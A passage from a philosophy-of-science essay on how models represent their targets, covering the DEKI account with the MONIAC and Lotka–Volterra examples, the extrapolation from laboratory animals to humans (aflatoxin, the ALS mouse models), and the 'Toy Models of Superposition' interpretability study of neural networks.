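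So far this result is only about the model, and no machine is perfectly precise. Frigg and Nguyen suppose a key that turns each exact value into a range of 4 per cent either side. Applying this key to the change gives a fall of between £192 billion and £208 billion. The economist then imputes this fall to Britain, claiming that if exports rise by the corresponding amount, the country's surplus balances will fall by an amount in that range.

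The same machine and readings can support different conclusions, depending on how the key is worded. Suppose the economist applies the 4 per cent to each reading instead of to the change. The first reading becomes a range from £2.88 trillion to £3.12 trillion, and the second a range from about £2.69 trillion to £2.91 trillion. The ranges overlap, so the economist cannot even say that the balances would fall.

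DEKI is more exact than rival accounts about what has to be specified, but it does not provide the specifications. Frigg and Nguyen do not say which key a scientist should use or how denotation arises, except that it often comes from language, as when someone writes "Britain" on a label. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda, who apply the account to laboratory animals in *Representing with model organisms*, object that it also leaves the notion of a target undefined, so that the target could be a whole organism or a single process inside it. No single key could suit economics, biology and fluid dynamics, which is a defence of the account, but DEKI will not help anyone who has a model and does not know how to translate its results.

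### When the key is clear and the answer is false

Millson and Risjord made a more serious objection, that DEKI cannot distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones. Frigg and Nguyen (2022) defended the account in *DEKI and the Mislocation of Justification*. Elsewhere, they have distinguished two ways an inference can be correct. It is derivationally correct if the user has read the model properly, with the right interpretation and key, and factually correct if the target has the property imputed to it. Sartori explains that the reasons for believing an inference is factually correct have to come from outside the model.

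A map's key can be precise and correctly applied and still give the wrong distance. Suppose the key to a Mercator map equates one centimetre with 200 kilometres, which is accurate at the equator. A ten-centimetre line running due east from Paris then converts to 2,000 kilometres, but the real distance is only about 1,300 kilometres, because a Mercator map stretches places more the further they are from the equator. A better key would correct for latitude. Mapmakers can write one because they know the shape of the Earth from sources other than the map.

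Economists who used the machine had no such correction available. Suppose a country's factories and workers are already fully occupied when new foreign orders arrive. Opening the exports valve increases the flow of income, and an economist who interprets that flow as output will predict higher output. But the machine "made no provision for inflation", according to an article quoted by Mises Wire. In a country with no spare capacity, much of the extra spending would raise prices instead, so the prediction would be false even though the economist had read the machine correctly.

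Precision alone would not make the machine an accurate model of an economy. Engineering New Zealand's *MONIAC and Bill Phillips* reports that Phillips and Newlyn could calibrate it to within 2 per cent. That figure presumably describes how closely the water followed the equations the machine was meant to solve. A real economy could depart from those equations by much more than 2 per cent.

One response is to choose a key that claims less. The Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey are an example. If V is the number of prey and P the number of predators,

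dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a how readily predators catch prey, and b how well they turn food into offspring. Over a full cycle the prey average m/(ab) and the predators r/a. If fishing removes a share f of both in each period, r falls by f and m rises by f, so the averages become (m + f)/(ab) and (r − f)/a. Fishing both kinds therefore increases the average number of prey, which few people would guess. If r and m are both 0.5 and f is 0.1, the prey average rises by 20 per cent and the predator average falls by 20 per cent.

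In the model this always happens, as long as f is smaller than r. Real fish differ in age and size and die of hunger and disease, so it would be rash to use a key that applied the 20 per cent unchanged to the Adriatic. Sartori cites a more cautious key of Nguyen's, on which fishing only makes the ratio of prey to predators more susceptible to rising. This weaker claim is more likely to be true, but it still needs evidence. The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra had built the model to explain why predatory fish became relatively more common in the Adriatic when the First World War interrupted fishing, so the wartime catches could not also serve as an independent test. Later researchers changed the model's assumptions to see whether the effect still appeared. This could show that the effect did not depend on one convenient simplification, but showing that it happens in the sea would require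 evidence about real fish.

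## Laboratory animals and extrapolation to humans

Vito Volterra chose every term in his predator-prey equations, so it is possible to list everything that went into the model. This can't be done for a mouse, because although breeders have shaped some of its traits, most of its biology comes from evolution and much of it is still unknown. Researchers can therefore discover things in a mouse that no one had assumed, but they may find it hard to tell which of these are also true of people.

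### What makes a species a model organism

Biologists experiment on many species but call only some of them model organisms. The list recognised by the US National Institutes of Health eventually had thirteen, including the mouse, the rat, the zebrafish, the fruit fly, baker's yeast, thale cress (a small weed) and the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Ankeny and Leonelli (2020), in *Model Organisms*, argue that these species stand out because biologists use them to represent a wide range of organisms and phenomena. "Representational scope" is the range of organisms to which biologists extend their results. "Representational target" is the range of phenomena they study in the species, from single genes to metabolism, and differs from a model's target in the usual sense.

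Biologists use red-eared terrapins to study how shells develop in turtles, so the terrapins have a narrow target (one phenomenon) and a narrow scope (one group of animals). The roundworm's target and scope are both broad. For example, biologists identified the genes that make some of its cells die on schedule, and later found corresponding genes in humans. Early on, they had little evidence for such a wide scope. They assumed that evolution had preserved basic biological mechanisms, and could check this in detail only after sequencing the genomes.

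Ankeny and Leonelli's third idea is the "repertoire", the combination of methods, institutions, funding and shared assumptions that keeps research on a species going. Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory sent standardised fruit flies to other laboratories in the 1920s. The Jackson Laboratory has supplied mice since the 1930s, and a formal centre has supplied roundworms since 1978. Researchers in different countries can therefore work on nearly identical animals and pool their results in databases.

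A repertoire makes results easier to repeat and compare, but it does not make the animal more like a human, and can even make it less so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes efforts to re-expose laboratory mice to microbes, because animals kept in tightly controlled conditions may be a poor guide to patients.

Ankeny and Leonelli connect their account to Morgan and Morrison's by treating organisms as mediators between a question and the world. A laboratory animal is partly an artefact, but it is also partly a sample of nature, so it can surprise researchers with features that nobody built into it. In 1983, for example, researchers discovered that the homeobox, a stretch of DNA found in fruit flies, also occurs across the animal kingdom.

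### Are laboratory animals models at all?

Levy and Currie argue in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* that biologists justify conclusions drawn from animals differently from those drawn from equations. Volterra compared known features of his equations with known features of the fish. Morgan had no comparable list of features shared by flies and cats, but he still applied his findings about heredity in flies to cats as well. Levy and Currie interpret this as extrapolation from a sample, the fly, to a wider class of organisms.

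They describe two kinds of evidence that can support this step, one of which is circumstantial. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse by experimenting on a very large nerve fibre in the squid. They found that its membrane lets through sodium and then potassium. Earlier work had shown that changing the amounts of sodium and potassium had similar effects in frogs, crustaceans and other organisms, so Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that the mechanism might be the same in those organisms.

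The other kind of evidence is shared ancestry. The colossal squid lives too deep for biologists to measure how fast it uses energy. In 2010 Rui Rosa and Brad Seibel estimated the rate from smaller squid in the same family. If these relatives share a trait, their common ancestor probably had it, and the colossal squid probably inherited it. The estimate was low enough to suggest that the colossal squid waits for prey instead of chasing it. Such inferences are safest for basic mechanisms, which evolution seldom changes.

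Levy and Currie allow that an organism can also serve as a theoretical model. In 2012, William Ratcliff and colleagues selected yeast for larger size, and the cells evolved into clumps. They were studying how multicellular life might begin, rather than yeast or its relatives in particular.

Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, replies that the contrast is only a matter of degree. Volterra also needed background assumptions to link his equations to fish, and breeders alter laboratory animals a good deal. More importantly, biologists often have to modify a result from one species before applying it to another. One protein largely organises how DNA folds in vertebrates, but in flies it sits at only 28 per cent of the corresponding boundaries, and other proteins probably matter more. A biologist who studies folding in flies must therefore match proteins by function.

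Sartori calls a rule of this kind a "local key", using the idea of a key from Frigg and Nguyen's DEKI account. Drug doses are a simpler example. Suppose that 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight helps mice. Scaling by weight alone gives a 60-kilogram person 600 milligrams. The US Food and Drug Administration's usual conversion, which allows for body surface area, multiplies the dose per kilogram by 3/37:

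10 × 3/37 × 60 ≈ 49 milligrams

The two keys differ by a factor of twelve, so "the mouse dose" means little until somebody chooses one. But neither key can show whether the drug will work. Sartori says researchers need evidence from the wider repertoire for that. Rorot (2025), in *Looking for keys in model organisms*, adds that researchers who adopt a new species start with incomplete "key-sketches" and have to fill them in as they go.

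The philosopher Marcel Weber puts less weight on representation and values model organisms mainly because researchers can intervene in them to find out what causes what. Much of the work on fruit flies was "preparative experimentation", which produced strains and techniques without testing any particular hypothesis. One such technique lets biologists switch on a chosen gene at a chosen place in the body. They developed it in flies and now use it in zebrafish and mice. Weber also objects that a model needs a fixed rule for what each part stands for, and that an organism with so many uses has no such rule. Sartori answers that equations have no single fixed rule either, since scientists apply the same ones to quite different systems. Sartori's reply seems right, but Weber's emphasis on intervention is still useful because it explains why researchers can be so confident about causes in flies,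 although it does not establish whether the same causes operate in people.

Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda offer a compromise. They call an organism a "carrier" and say that biologists make a model by selecting and interpreting certain parts of it. One of their examples is the ABC model of flower development, which came from work on thale cress and snapdragons. The model includes three kinds of gene activity: A alone produces sepals, A with B produces petals, B with C produces stamens, and C alone produces carpels, the female parts. It leaves out the plant's roots and leaves. On this view, the ABC model mediates between thale cress and other flowering plants, whereas Ankeny and Leonelli would give that role to thale cress itself.

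*Modeling versatility as the hallmark of model organisms* adds that a single organism can support many models, each with its own scope. One model built from mice might apply only to mice and their close relatives, while another might apply to all mammals. In practice, nobody can say whether the mouse is a good model of a human being without first naming the mechanism in question.

### The extrapolator's circle

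Researchers use animals to find out things about people that they cannot learn by studying people. But to trust the result, they need to know that the animal is like a person in the respects that matter, and this seems to require the knowledge about people that they were using the animal to get. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle and discussed it in the book *Across the Boundaries*. Some critics of animal research conclude from it that animal experiments can suggest hypotheses about humans but cannot support them.

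One way around the problem is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that ignorance then makes extrapolation easier to justify, because the less researchers know about two species, the fewer differences they can name.

The assumption is also not very reliable, even between closely related species. *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species* (Gold, Manley and Ames 1992) compared cancer tests in rats, mice and hamsters. A chemical that caused cancer in one species did so in a second about 75 per cent of the time. About half of the chemicals tested in each species cause cancer, so chance alone would give about 50 per cent.

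Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that grow on crops such as maize and peanuts. It causes liver cancer in rats, but experiments on mice had not found the same effect. People exposed to more aflatoxin had more liver cancer, but this was only a correlation, and hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer, is common in many of the same places. Feeding people aflatoxin to settle the matter would have been unethical. Researchers had to decide whether humans were more like rats or more like mice, and they could not use ancestry to decide, because rats and mice are equally closely related to us.

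Steel's solution is "comparative process tracing". Researchers first work out, in the animal, the steps that lead from cause to effect. They then compare the species only at those steps where a difference is likely and would change the result. For aflatoxin the steps are roughly these:

1. Enzymes in the liver turn aflatoxin into a reactive substance.
2. Other enzymes make some of this substance harmless.
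3. What is left binds to guanine, one of the four bases of DNA.
4. The damaged DNA mutates, and some of the mutations lead to cancer.

Species often differ in how they process poisons, so the first two steps were the obvious ones to compare. The first step was similar in all three species, though faster in mice. At the second, mice were extremely effective at making the substance harmless, but rats and humans were not. Researchers also saw the substance bind to DNA in the livers of living rats, and found the expected mutations in rats and in human cells grown in the laboratory. Steel concluded that the rat was a better model for humans than the mouse.

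Researchers using the method can save further work by checking a late step. If any important difference at steps 1 or 2 would alter the amount of damaged DNA at step 3, they can measure that damage and skip the earlier steps. Human cells had more of this damage than rat cells did, so the effect in rats might be a lower limit for the effect in people. But Trott rightly points out that the human cells were in a dish while the rat cells were in living animals, which may explain the difference.

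Comparative process tracing avoids the circle in its strict form, because none of the comparisons required knowing already that aflatoxin causes cancer in people. Researchers did need general knowledge of how species differ in handling poisons, and some access to human tissue. They also had to assume that no important difference lay elsewhere. Comparing species at a late step cannot rule out differences after that step, so if humans repaired damaged DNA much better than rats, similar damage at step 3 could still lead to fewer cancers in humans. The human mutations at step 4 reduced this worry but did not remove it.

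The rat experiments and the human studies made up for each other's limits. The experiments showed that aflatoxin can cause liver cancer, and the studies of exposed people showed that exposure is associated with the disease in humans. A completely new drug has no such human studies, so it is much harder to avoid the circle of needing human evidence to justify extrapolating from animals. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares four strategies, including Steel's, and argues that extrapolation becomes more reliable the more directly researchers establish that the mechanisms are similar. But direct comparison requires more of the human research that the animal was meant to reduce.

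Steel's aflatoxin example also needs correcting, because the contrast with rats holds only for adult mice. Newborn mice, which have low levels of the enzymes that make aflatoxin harmless, do develop liver tumours after receiving it. This is consistent with Steel's method, in which researchers have to compare mechanisms and can't rely on species alone.

### Standard strains, knockouts and disease models

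A standard strain is a population that breeders have made as uniform as possible. For an inbred strain of mice, they mate brothers with sisters for at least twenty generations, until the animals are almost genetically identical. Biologists often call the standard form of an organism the "wild type", although it may differ considerably from anything in the wild. Biologists use a standard strain mainly as a baseline. If two groups of mice from one strain receive different treatments and then differ, genetic differences are unlikely to be the reason.

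In a gene knockout, researchers disable one gene and compare the altered animals with unaltered ones to find out what the gene does. In 2010 Zoran Ilic, Stewart Sell and colleagues reported that aflatoxin did far more damage to the DNA of mice lacking the gene for GSTA3, one of the enzymes from step 2, than to the DNA of ordinary mice. This is Weber's kind of intervention, and it tests Steel's explanation more directly than a comparison between species can, because the two groups of mice differed mainly in one gene, while rats and mice differ in thousands of ways. Knockout results can still be misleading, because other genes sometimes compensate for the missing one.

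A disease model is an animal with a condition that stands in for a human illness. Researchers may produce the condition by disabling or adding a gene, giving a drug, or performing surgery. They often reproduce symptoms without knowing the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that for illnesses such as schizophrenia, researchers may look only for a trait they can measure in several species, such as poor working memory.

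Disabling a gene linked to a disease does not always produce a model of that disease, as work on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) shows. ALS kills the nerve cells that control movement, and most patients die within a few years. In 1993 researchers found that some families with ALS carry mutations in a gene called SOD1. The mutations seem to cause ALS by making the protein harmful, rather than by stopping the gene from working, which was the obvious first guess. Knockout mice, which have no working SOD1 gene, helped to show this because they do not develop ALS. Mice that receive many copies of a mutated human SOD1 gene, however, become paralysed and die at about four or five months.

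### Three kinds of validity

In 1984 the psychologist Paul Willner proposed judging animal models of depression by three standards, which researchers now apply to many diseases. Face validity means the animal's condition looks like the human one. Construct validity means the two conditions have the same underlying cause. Predictive validity means what happens in the animal, especially its response to treatment, is a good guide to what will happen in patients.

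The SOD1 mouse has strong face validity. Its muscles weaken, it becomes paralysed, and it loses the same kind of nerve cells as patients do. Its construct validity depends on which patients it is supposed to represent. For those with SOD1 mutations it is fairly good, although the mice make much more of the harmful protein than any patient. But only about 2 per cent of people with ALS have these mutations. In nearly all the others, a different protein, TDP-43, forms clumps in the nerve cells, which is not typical of SOD1 cases. A comparison of the kind Steel recommends might have raised doubts about the mouse, but researchers did not identify the clumps until 2006.

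By then, doctors were already testing minocycline, a common antibiotic, on patients because several groups had reported in 2002 that it delayed the disease in SOD1 mice and lengthened their lives. Paul Gordon and colleagues gave either minocycline or a placebo to 412 patients for nine months, and published the results in 2007. They measured decline on a 48-point scale of everyday abilities such as walking, speaking and swallowing. Patients on minocycline declined 25 per cent faster than those on the placebo, losing an average of 1.30 points a month rather than 1.04.

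Minocycline may have failed in patients because they respond to it differently from mice, but the mouse results may also have been wrong. In 2008 Sean Scott and colleagues at the ALS Therapy Development Institute reported on more than 70 drugs that they had tested in 18,000 SOD1 mice. None had a statistically significant effect on survival, even though earlier studies had found that several of them worked. Scott's group thought that most of the published benefits were probably noise. Male and female mice live for different lengths of time, some mice die of unrelated causes, and some lose copies of the added gene, so small groups can easily differ by chance. If minocycline never helped the mice, we can learn little from its failure in patients about how well the mouse predicts human responses.

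A later drug, tofersen, was a fairer test, because it reduces production of the SOD1 protein and doctors gave it only to patients with SOD1 mutations. It lengthened the lives of SOD1 mice and rats. In a trial with 108 patients, it lowered levels of the protein but had not significantly slowed their decline after 28 weeks. US regulators approved it in 2023 because it also reduced a marker of nerve damage in the blood, and they considered this reduction reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

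## The toy model of superposition and what manipulating it shows

Unlike a laboratory mouse, a small neural network is entirely artificial, but training can still produce weights that surprise the people who set it up. This happened with a toy model that researchers at the AI company Anthropic and Harvard published in 2022.

### Features, neurons and directions

People who study the inside of a network would like each neuron, a single number in a layer's activations, to respond to one recognisable property of the input. Some neurons do, such as those found in image classifiers that respond to curves or to dogs' heads. Others are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and in 2022 most neurons in language models seemed to be of this kind.

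In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. A feature is a property of the input, and they suppose that the network stores each one as a direction in its activations, which need not line up with any neuron. With two neurons, the activations are a point on a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles but many more if they can overlap. Overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. If features are rarely active at the same time, the benefit of storing more of them may outweigh the interference.

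Other researchers had suggested superposition earlier, but it was hard to check in a real network because nobody knew which features the network represented. Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves and trained small networks on data made from them.

### What went into the toy model

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is 0 with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze x into a shorter list h of m numbers, and then restore it:

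h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature, and the column Wᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i. Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side, b is a list of adjustable constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of WᵀW measure how much the directions overlap. An entry is 0 if two features are at right angles, and negative if they point away from each other. Training lowers the loss

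L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the sum runs over all features and inputs, and Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Three of these assumptions came from observation. Features are sparse, since most parts of a photograph contain no dog's head and most words do not refer to Martin Luther King. Features also seem to outnumber neurons, since language models store information about many obscure people. Some features matter more than others for the task.

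Theory supplied much of the mathematics. Work on compressed sensing had shown that one can often recover a long list of numbers from a short summary if most of the numbers are zero. It also gave a reason for decoding with Wᵀ, which would undo W exactly if all the directions were at right angles. Earlier theoretical work provided a baseline by showing that a linear network, which has no ReLU, does best by storing the m most important features and dropping the rest.

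Some choices came from neither the theory nor the data. Elhage and colleagues call the even spread of feature values between 0 and 1 arbitrary. The toy network's task is to reproduce a list of features, which real networks don't do. The list represents the activations of an imagined, much larger network with a neuron for every feature, and the toy network is supposed to be a compressed version of that network. This picture plays a role like that of Frisch's rocking horse, since neither source required it.

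### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. It can be worked out by hand if both features are equally important, are always 0 or 1, and are active independently with probability p = 1 − S.

The network can keep one feature and give up on the other. Its best guess for the missing feature is the average value, p, which the bias can supply. The guess is off by 1 − p with probability p, and off by p with probability 1 − p, so the average squared error is

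p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Alternatively, the network can store the two features as opposites, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. The outputs are then ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

| Input | Probability | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1 − p)² | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | p(1 − p) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | p(1 − p) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | p² | (0, 0) | 2 |

Superposition makes a mistake only when both features are active and cancel out, so its average loss is 2p². At p = 0.1, the average loss is 0.09 for keeping one feature and 0.02 for superposition. At p = 0.5, the losses are 0.25 and 0.5, so keeping one feature is better. The two are equal at p = 1/3.

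Superposition gives a lower loss here only because of the ReLU. Without it, an absent feature would come out as −1 whenever its opposite was active. Even with the best biases, storing two features in opposite directions would then give a loss of 2p(1 − p). For every value of p, this is twice the loss from storing only one feature.

Whether superposition is better also depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, dropping it gives a loss of 0.1p(1 − p), while storing both gives a loss of 1.1p², so superposition is better only if p is below 1/12.

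### Sparsity and importance

Elhage and colleagues mapped the same trade-off with trained networks. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and varied how often the features were active from always to one time in a hundred. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The map has three regions: one where the network leaves out the second feature, one where it stores both features in opposite directions, and one where it gives the only dimension to the second feature and drops the first. They got a similar map by calculating how the three arrangements compare, without training any networks.

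"Toy Models of Superposition" describes the sudden change between regions as a phase change, like water freezing. The worked example also has a phase change, in which the arrangement with the lowest loss switches from opposites to a single feature as p rises past 1/3. The minimum loss does not jump at that point, but its slope drops abruptly from 4/3 to 1/3.

In larger networks, the change spread from the least important features upwards. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network stored only the five most important. As they made the features rarer, the network began to store less important ones in opposite pairs, and eventually even the most important features shared dimensions. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

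### Polygons and polytopes

To study sparsity alone, Elhage and colleagues gave 400 features equal importance and trained networks with 30 dimensions. One might expect the number of features per dimension to rise smoothly as features become rarer. Instead it stayed at two over a wide range, because the features had settled into opposite pairs. They then defined the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

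Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one. The denominator adds up how strongly every feature, including feature i itself, points along that direction. For a pair of opposites, D is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For three features at 120 degrees to each other in a plane, each overlap is −1/2, so D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The three shares add up to the two dimensions of the plane.

In the trained networks, these shares clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular arrangement of points. Besides pairs and triangles, the networks formed tetrahedra (3/4), pentagons (2/5) and square antiprisms (3/8), which look like cubes with one face twisted. Several of these shapes, which are all polytopes, also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel each other settle on a sphere. This is because minimising interference amounts to spreading points over a sphere when features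 have equal importance and their directions have equal length.

When features are unequal, these shapes distort and then change into different ones. Five equal features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature rarer, its neighbours moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement dropped it and placed the other four in two opposite pairs. Training often got stuck in a worse arrangement, so they trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. The result therefore describes the best solution, which a single training run may not reach.

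### Features that occur together

In the worked example, storing two features as opposites fails only when both are active. The loss is zero if they never occur together and 2p if they always do, in which case it would be better to point both features the same way. Correlation should therefore affect the arrangement, and it did. The model stored features that never occurred together as opposites, and placed those that always occurred together at right angles or, if there was no room for that, side by side.

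One network had ten dimensions and two groups of ten features, and all the features in a group were active at the same time. The feature directions within each group were nearly at right angles, so the features hardly interfered with each other, although the network as a whole was in superposition.

The network sometimes merged correlated features, storing roughly the sum of the two and losing the difference, as principal component analysis, a much older statistical method, would also do. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, no pair merged when the features were active less than about 5 per cent of the time, and every pair merged when they were active between about 25 and 50 per cent.

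### Calculating in superposition

So far the networks had only stored and recovered features. Elhage and colleagues also wanted to know what individual neurons would do, so they added a ReLU to the middle layer. However, the task did not need the extra ReLU, and training produced networks that bypassed it. If the middle layer had biases, for example, training made them all positive, and the ReLU no longer had any effect.

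Elhage and colleagues then trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which could now be anywhere between −1 and 1. This takes two neurons for each feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20 features without sharing. They gave these networks 100 features. When features were common, each neuron handled one feature. When features were active one time in a thousand, every neuron handled many. At intermediate frequencies, a single network contained both kinds of neuron, and the neurons with only one feature tended to handle the most important features.

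Some neurons represented two features with unequal weights. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −1/2 for feature B, and output weights of 1/2 for A and 2 for B. If A is 1 and B is 0, the neuron's value is 2. It adds 1 to A's output, which is correct, and 4 to B's, which should be 0. If B is −1 and A is 0, the neuron's value is 1/2, and it adds 1 to B's output and only 1/4 to A's. A second neuron, which is active when A is, corrects the large error by pushing B's output below zero, so that the final ReLU sets it to zero. The network learned this arrangement during training, and the researchers found it by examining the weights.

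### Expected and unexpected results

The set-up made superposition likely because the features were sparse and outnumbered the dimensions, and the network had a ReLU. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to predict roughly when superposition will lower the loss, and the effects of correlation follow from similar reasoning. Training might still have failed to find these solutions, so the demonstration was useful. But it isn't evidence that real features are sparse and numerous.

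The fractions and polytopes were surprising, and so were the jumps during training, when features moved from one share of a dimension to another and the loss suddenly fell. Elhage and colleagues thought some of the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected it was partly peculiar to their toy model. That seems likely, since they found the neatest shapes by making all features independent, equally important and equally rare, which real features surely are not.

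Researchers at Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation), DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the main results with their own code, so a programming error is unlikely to explain them. Tom McGrath of DeepMind also solved the case of two features exactly, leaving out the biases, and found an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had missed. Both features have a weight of about 0.71, and the network outputs their average for each. In the worked example the loss is p(1 − p), the same as for keeping one feature. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the map of regions looks quite different if another function replaces the ReLU. The exact borders therefore depend on the choice of function, and we shouldn't expect them to be the same in a network built differently.

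A surprising result may still depend on the details of the set-up, even though the researchers did not knowingly build it in. Elhage and colleagues were much less sure that the geometry would generalise than that superposition would.

### Knuuttila's epistemic artifacts

The philosopher Tarja Knuuttila has tried to develop Morgan and Morrison's idea that people learn from models by building and manipulating them. Knuuttila calls models "epistemic artifacts", objects that people make to find something out. Knuuttila (2021), in *Epistemic artifacts and the modal dimension of modeling*, describes them as artificial systems of dependencies that scientists constrain to answer a particular question. Knuuttila starts from how scientists construct a model and what that lets them do, whereas philosophers have usually started from the relation between a finished model and its target.

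In the earlier paper, Knuuttila listed five characteristics of such objects. Modellers limit their design on purpose. The medium, whether equations, pipes or living cells, makes some inferences easier and others harder. Modellers often work backwards from a result they want to produce. People can handle the model in some concrete form, even if only as symbols on paper. Its justification comes partly from its ingredients and partly from comparison with other models, experiments and data.

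The toy model of superposition fits this description well. Its limits make the question answerable, because the researchers know every feature in the data. Two dimensions are a convenient medium because researchers can draw the directions on a page, but networks with two dimensions proved much harder to train than those with three. The justification comes from trained networks, hand calculations, McGrath's exact solution and the outside replications, although all of these concern the toy model and not any larger network.

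Elhage and colleagues manipulated their model in an unusual way. They chose the sparsity and importance of the features, but had to train a network to see what weights would result, whereas Samuelson could work out what followed from his choice of α and β. Training the network is more like selecting yeast for larger size and seeing what evolves.

Elhage and colleagues also intervened in both directions to test whether superposition is linked to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network go wrong. When they allowed alterations of up to a tenth of the average input's size, the damage more than tripled as superposition formed. They then trained networks to resist such attacks, and superposition decreased, but removing it completely required training against attacks 80 per cent as large as the input. This is good evidence of a link within the toy model, but they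 were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

### Learning without a target

Knuuttila argues that scientists can learn from a model that has no actual target, and gives two examples. One is from economics. In the 1960s Milton Friedman pointed out that changes in the money supply tend to come before changes in national income, and took this as evidence that money drives income. In 1970 James Tobin built a model economy in which the money supply merely responds to income, and showed that it produced the same timing. Tobin did not believe that any real economy worked like this, but the model was useful because it showed that Friedman's evidence about timing could not settle whether money drives income.

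The other example is the repressilator, a ring of three genes in which each gene suppresses the next. Biologists designed it with equations and simulations and then put it into bacteria, where it produced somewhat irregular oscillations. The three genes do not occur in this arrangement in nature, but the experiment showed that living cells can produce a rhythm in this way.

Knuuttila distinguishes internal from external representation to explain how such models can have meaning without a target. A road sign for a dangerous bend has a meaning even in a warehouse, because drivers know the system of signs, but it represents a particular bend only when it stands beside a road.

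The main superposition experiment can also be described without mentioning any other network. Researchers made the features rarer, trained the network again, and found that opposite pairs replaced single features. This shows how the network's arrangement of features depends on their rarity. That knowledge does require internal representation, since x₁ is a "feature" only because somebody interprets it as one. Sanches de Oliveira's *Making Artifactualism Leaner and Meaner* argues for an artifact account with no representational assumptions. But without any interpretation, the experiment would teach us only about tables of numbers, not about features.

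One finding applies beyond this particular network without needing a separate target. The toy network is itself a neural network, so it proves by example that neural networks can use superposition, just as the repressilator proved something about cells. Elhage and colleagues stress that superposition is the "ground truth" here, not merely a helpful way of describing the network afterwards. Tobin's model is a set of equations rather than an economy, so it could not prove as much about economies.

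But Elhage and colleagues designed the experiment with larger networks in mind. They varied sparsity and correlation because they thought real features differ in these ways. Knuuttila can accept this, since on the artifact account the question that led someone to build a model already connects it to the world. This connection explains why the researchers chose these experiments, but it doesn't guarantee that the results apply elsewhere.

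*Representation and Artefactualism* discusses the sharper objection that Tobin's model could compete with Friedman's only if both were about the same economies. It responds by giving Tobin's model a target after all, but reads the model only as a claim that real economies could work this way. The paper also allows for "preliminary models", which represent nothing in the world but help scientists build better models later. The toy model of superposition could be read either way. If it is read as a claim that a language model could store its features in superposition, it has a target, and the claim needs a key and some evidence about language models.

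Knuuttila is right that people can learn by manipulating a model before they settle on a target. Elhage and colleagues set out to understand neurons in larger networks, and then found the toy networks interesting in their own right. The pentagon and superposition are equally well established as facts about those toy networks. To decide which to look for in a language model, the researchers had to compare the toy model with what they already knew about larger networks.

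## From the toy model of superposition to large language models

When Elhage and colleagues published the toy model of superposition in 2022, they warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Many researchers still came to accept superposition as the reason neurons in language models were hard to interpret, and built methods based on that explanation. In late 2026, several groups used evidence about large networks to argue that the explanation was largely wrong for neurons.

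### How something could happen and how it does

In 2018 the philosophers Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann distinguished embedded toy models from autonomous ones. An embedded toy model belongs to a well-confirmed theory. The simple pendulum is an example, because physicists derive the corrections to its formula from mechanics. The formula can therefore help explain how real pendulums swing.

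An autonomous toy model is not based on such a theory. In Schelling's model of segregation, counters of two colours sit on a chequerboard, and a counter moves when too few of its neighbours match it. The colours separate even if each counter needs only a minority of matching neighbours to stay put. Real people also face house prices, laws and discrimination, so the model alone gives only a "how-possibly" explanation. It shows one way a city could become segregated, but not that any city became segregated that way.

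The superposition model is autonomous too. It draws on the well-established mathematics of compressed sensing, but nobody has a confirmed theory of which features a language model represents or how rare they are. Researchers could therefore use the toy model to give a how-possibly explanation of neurons that respond to unrelated things. This explanation was fairly strong because the toy model is itself a neural network, but only evidence from language models could show that it was true of them.

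The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that large networks can also function as toy models when scientists use them to study the world. One example is a network that sorts photographs of moles into cancerous and harmless ones. It works on images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, and its calculations do not resemble how a melanoma grows. A possible objection is that the network therefore does not represent melanomas and so cannot help anyone understand them.

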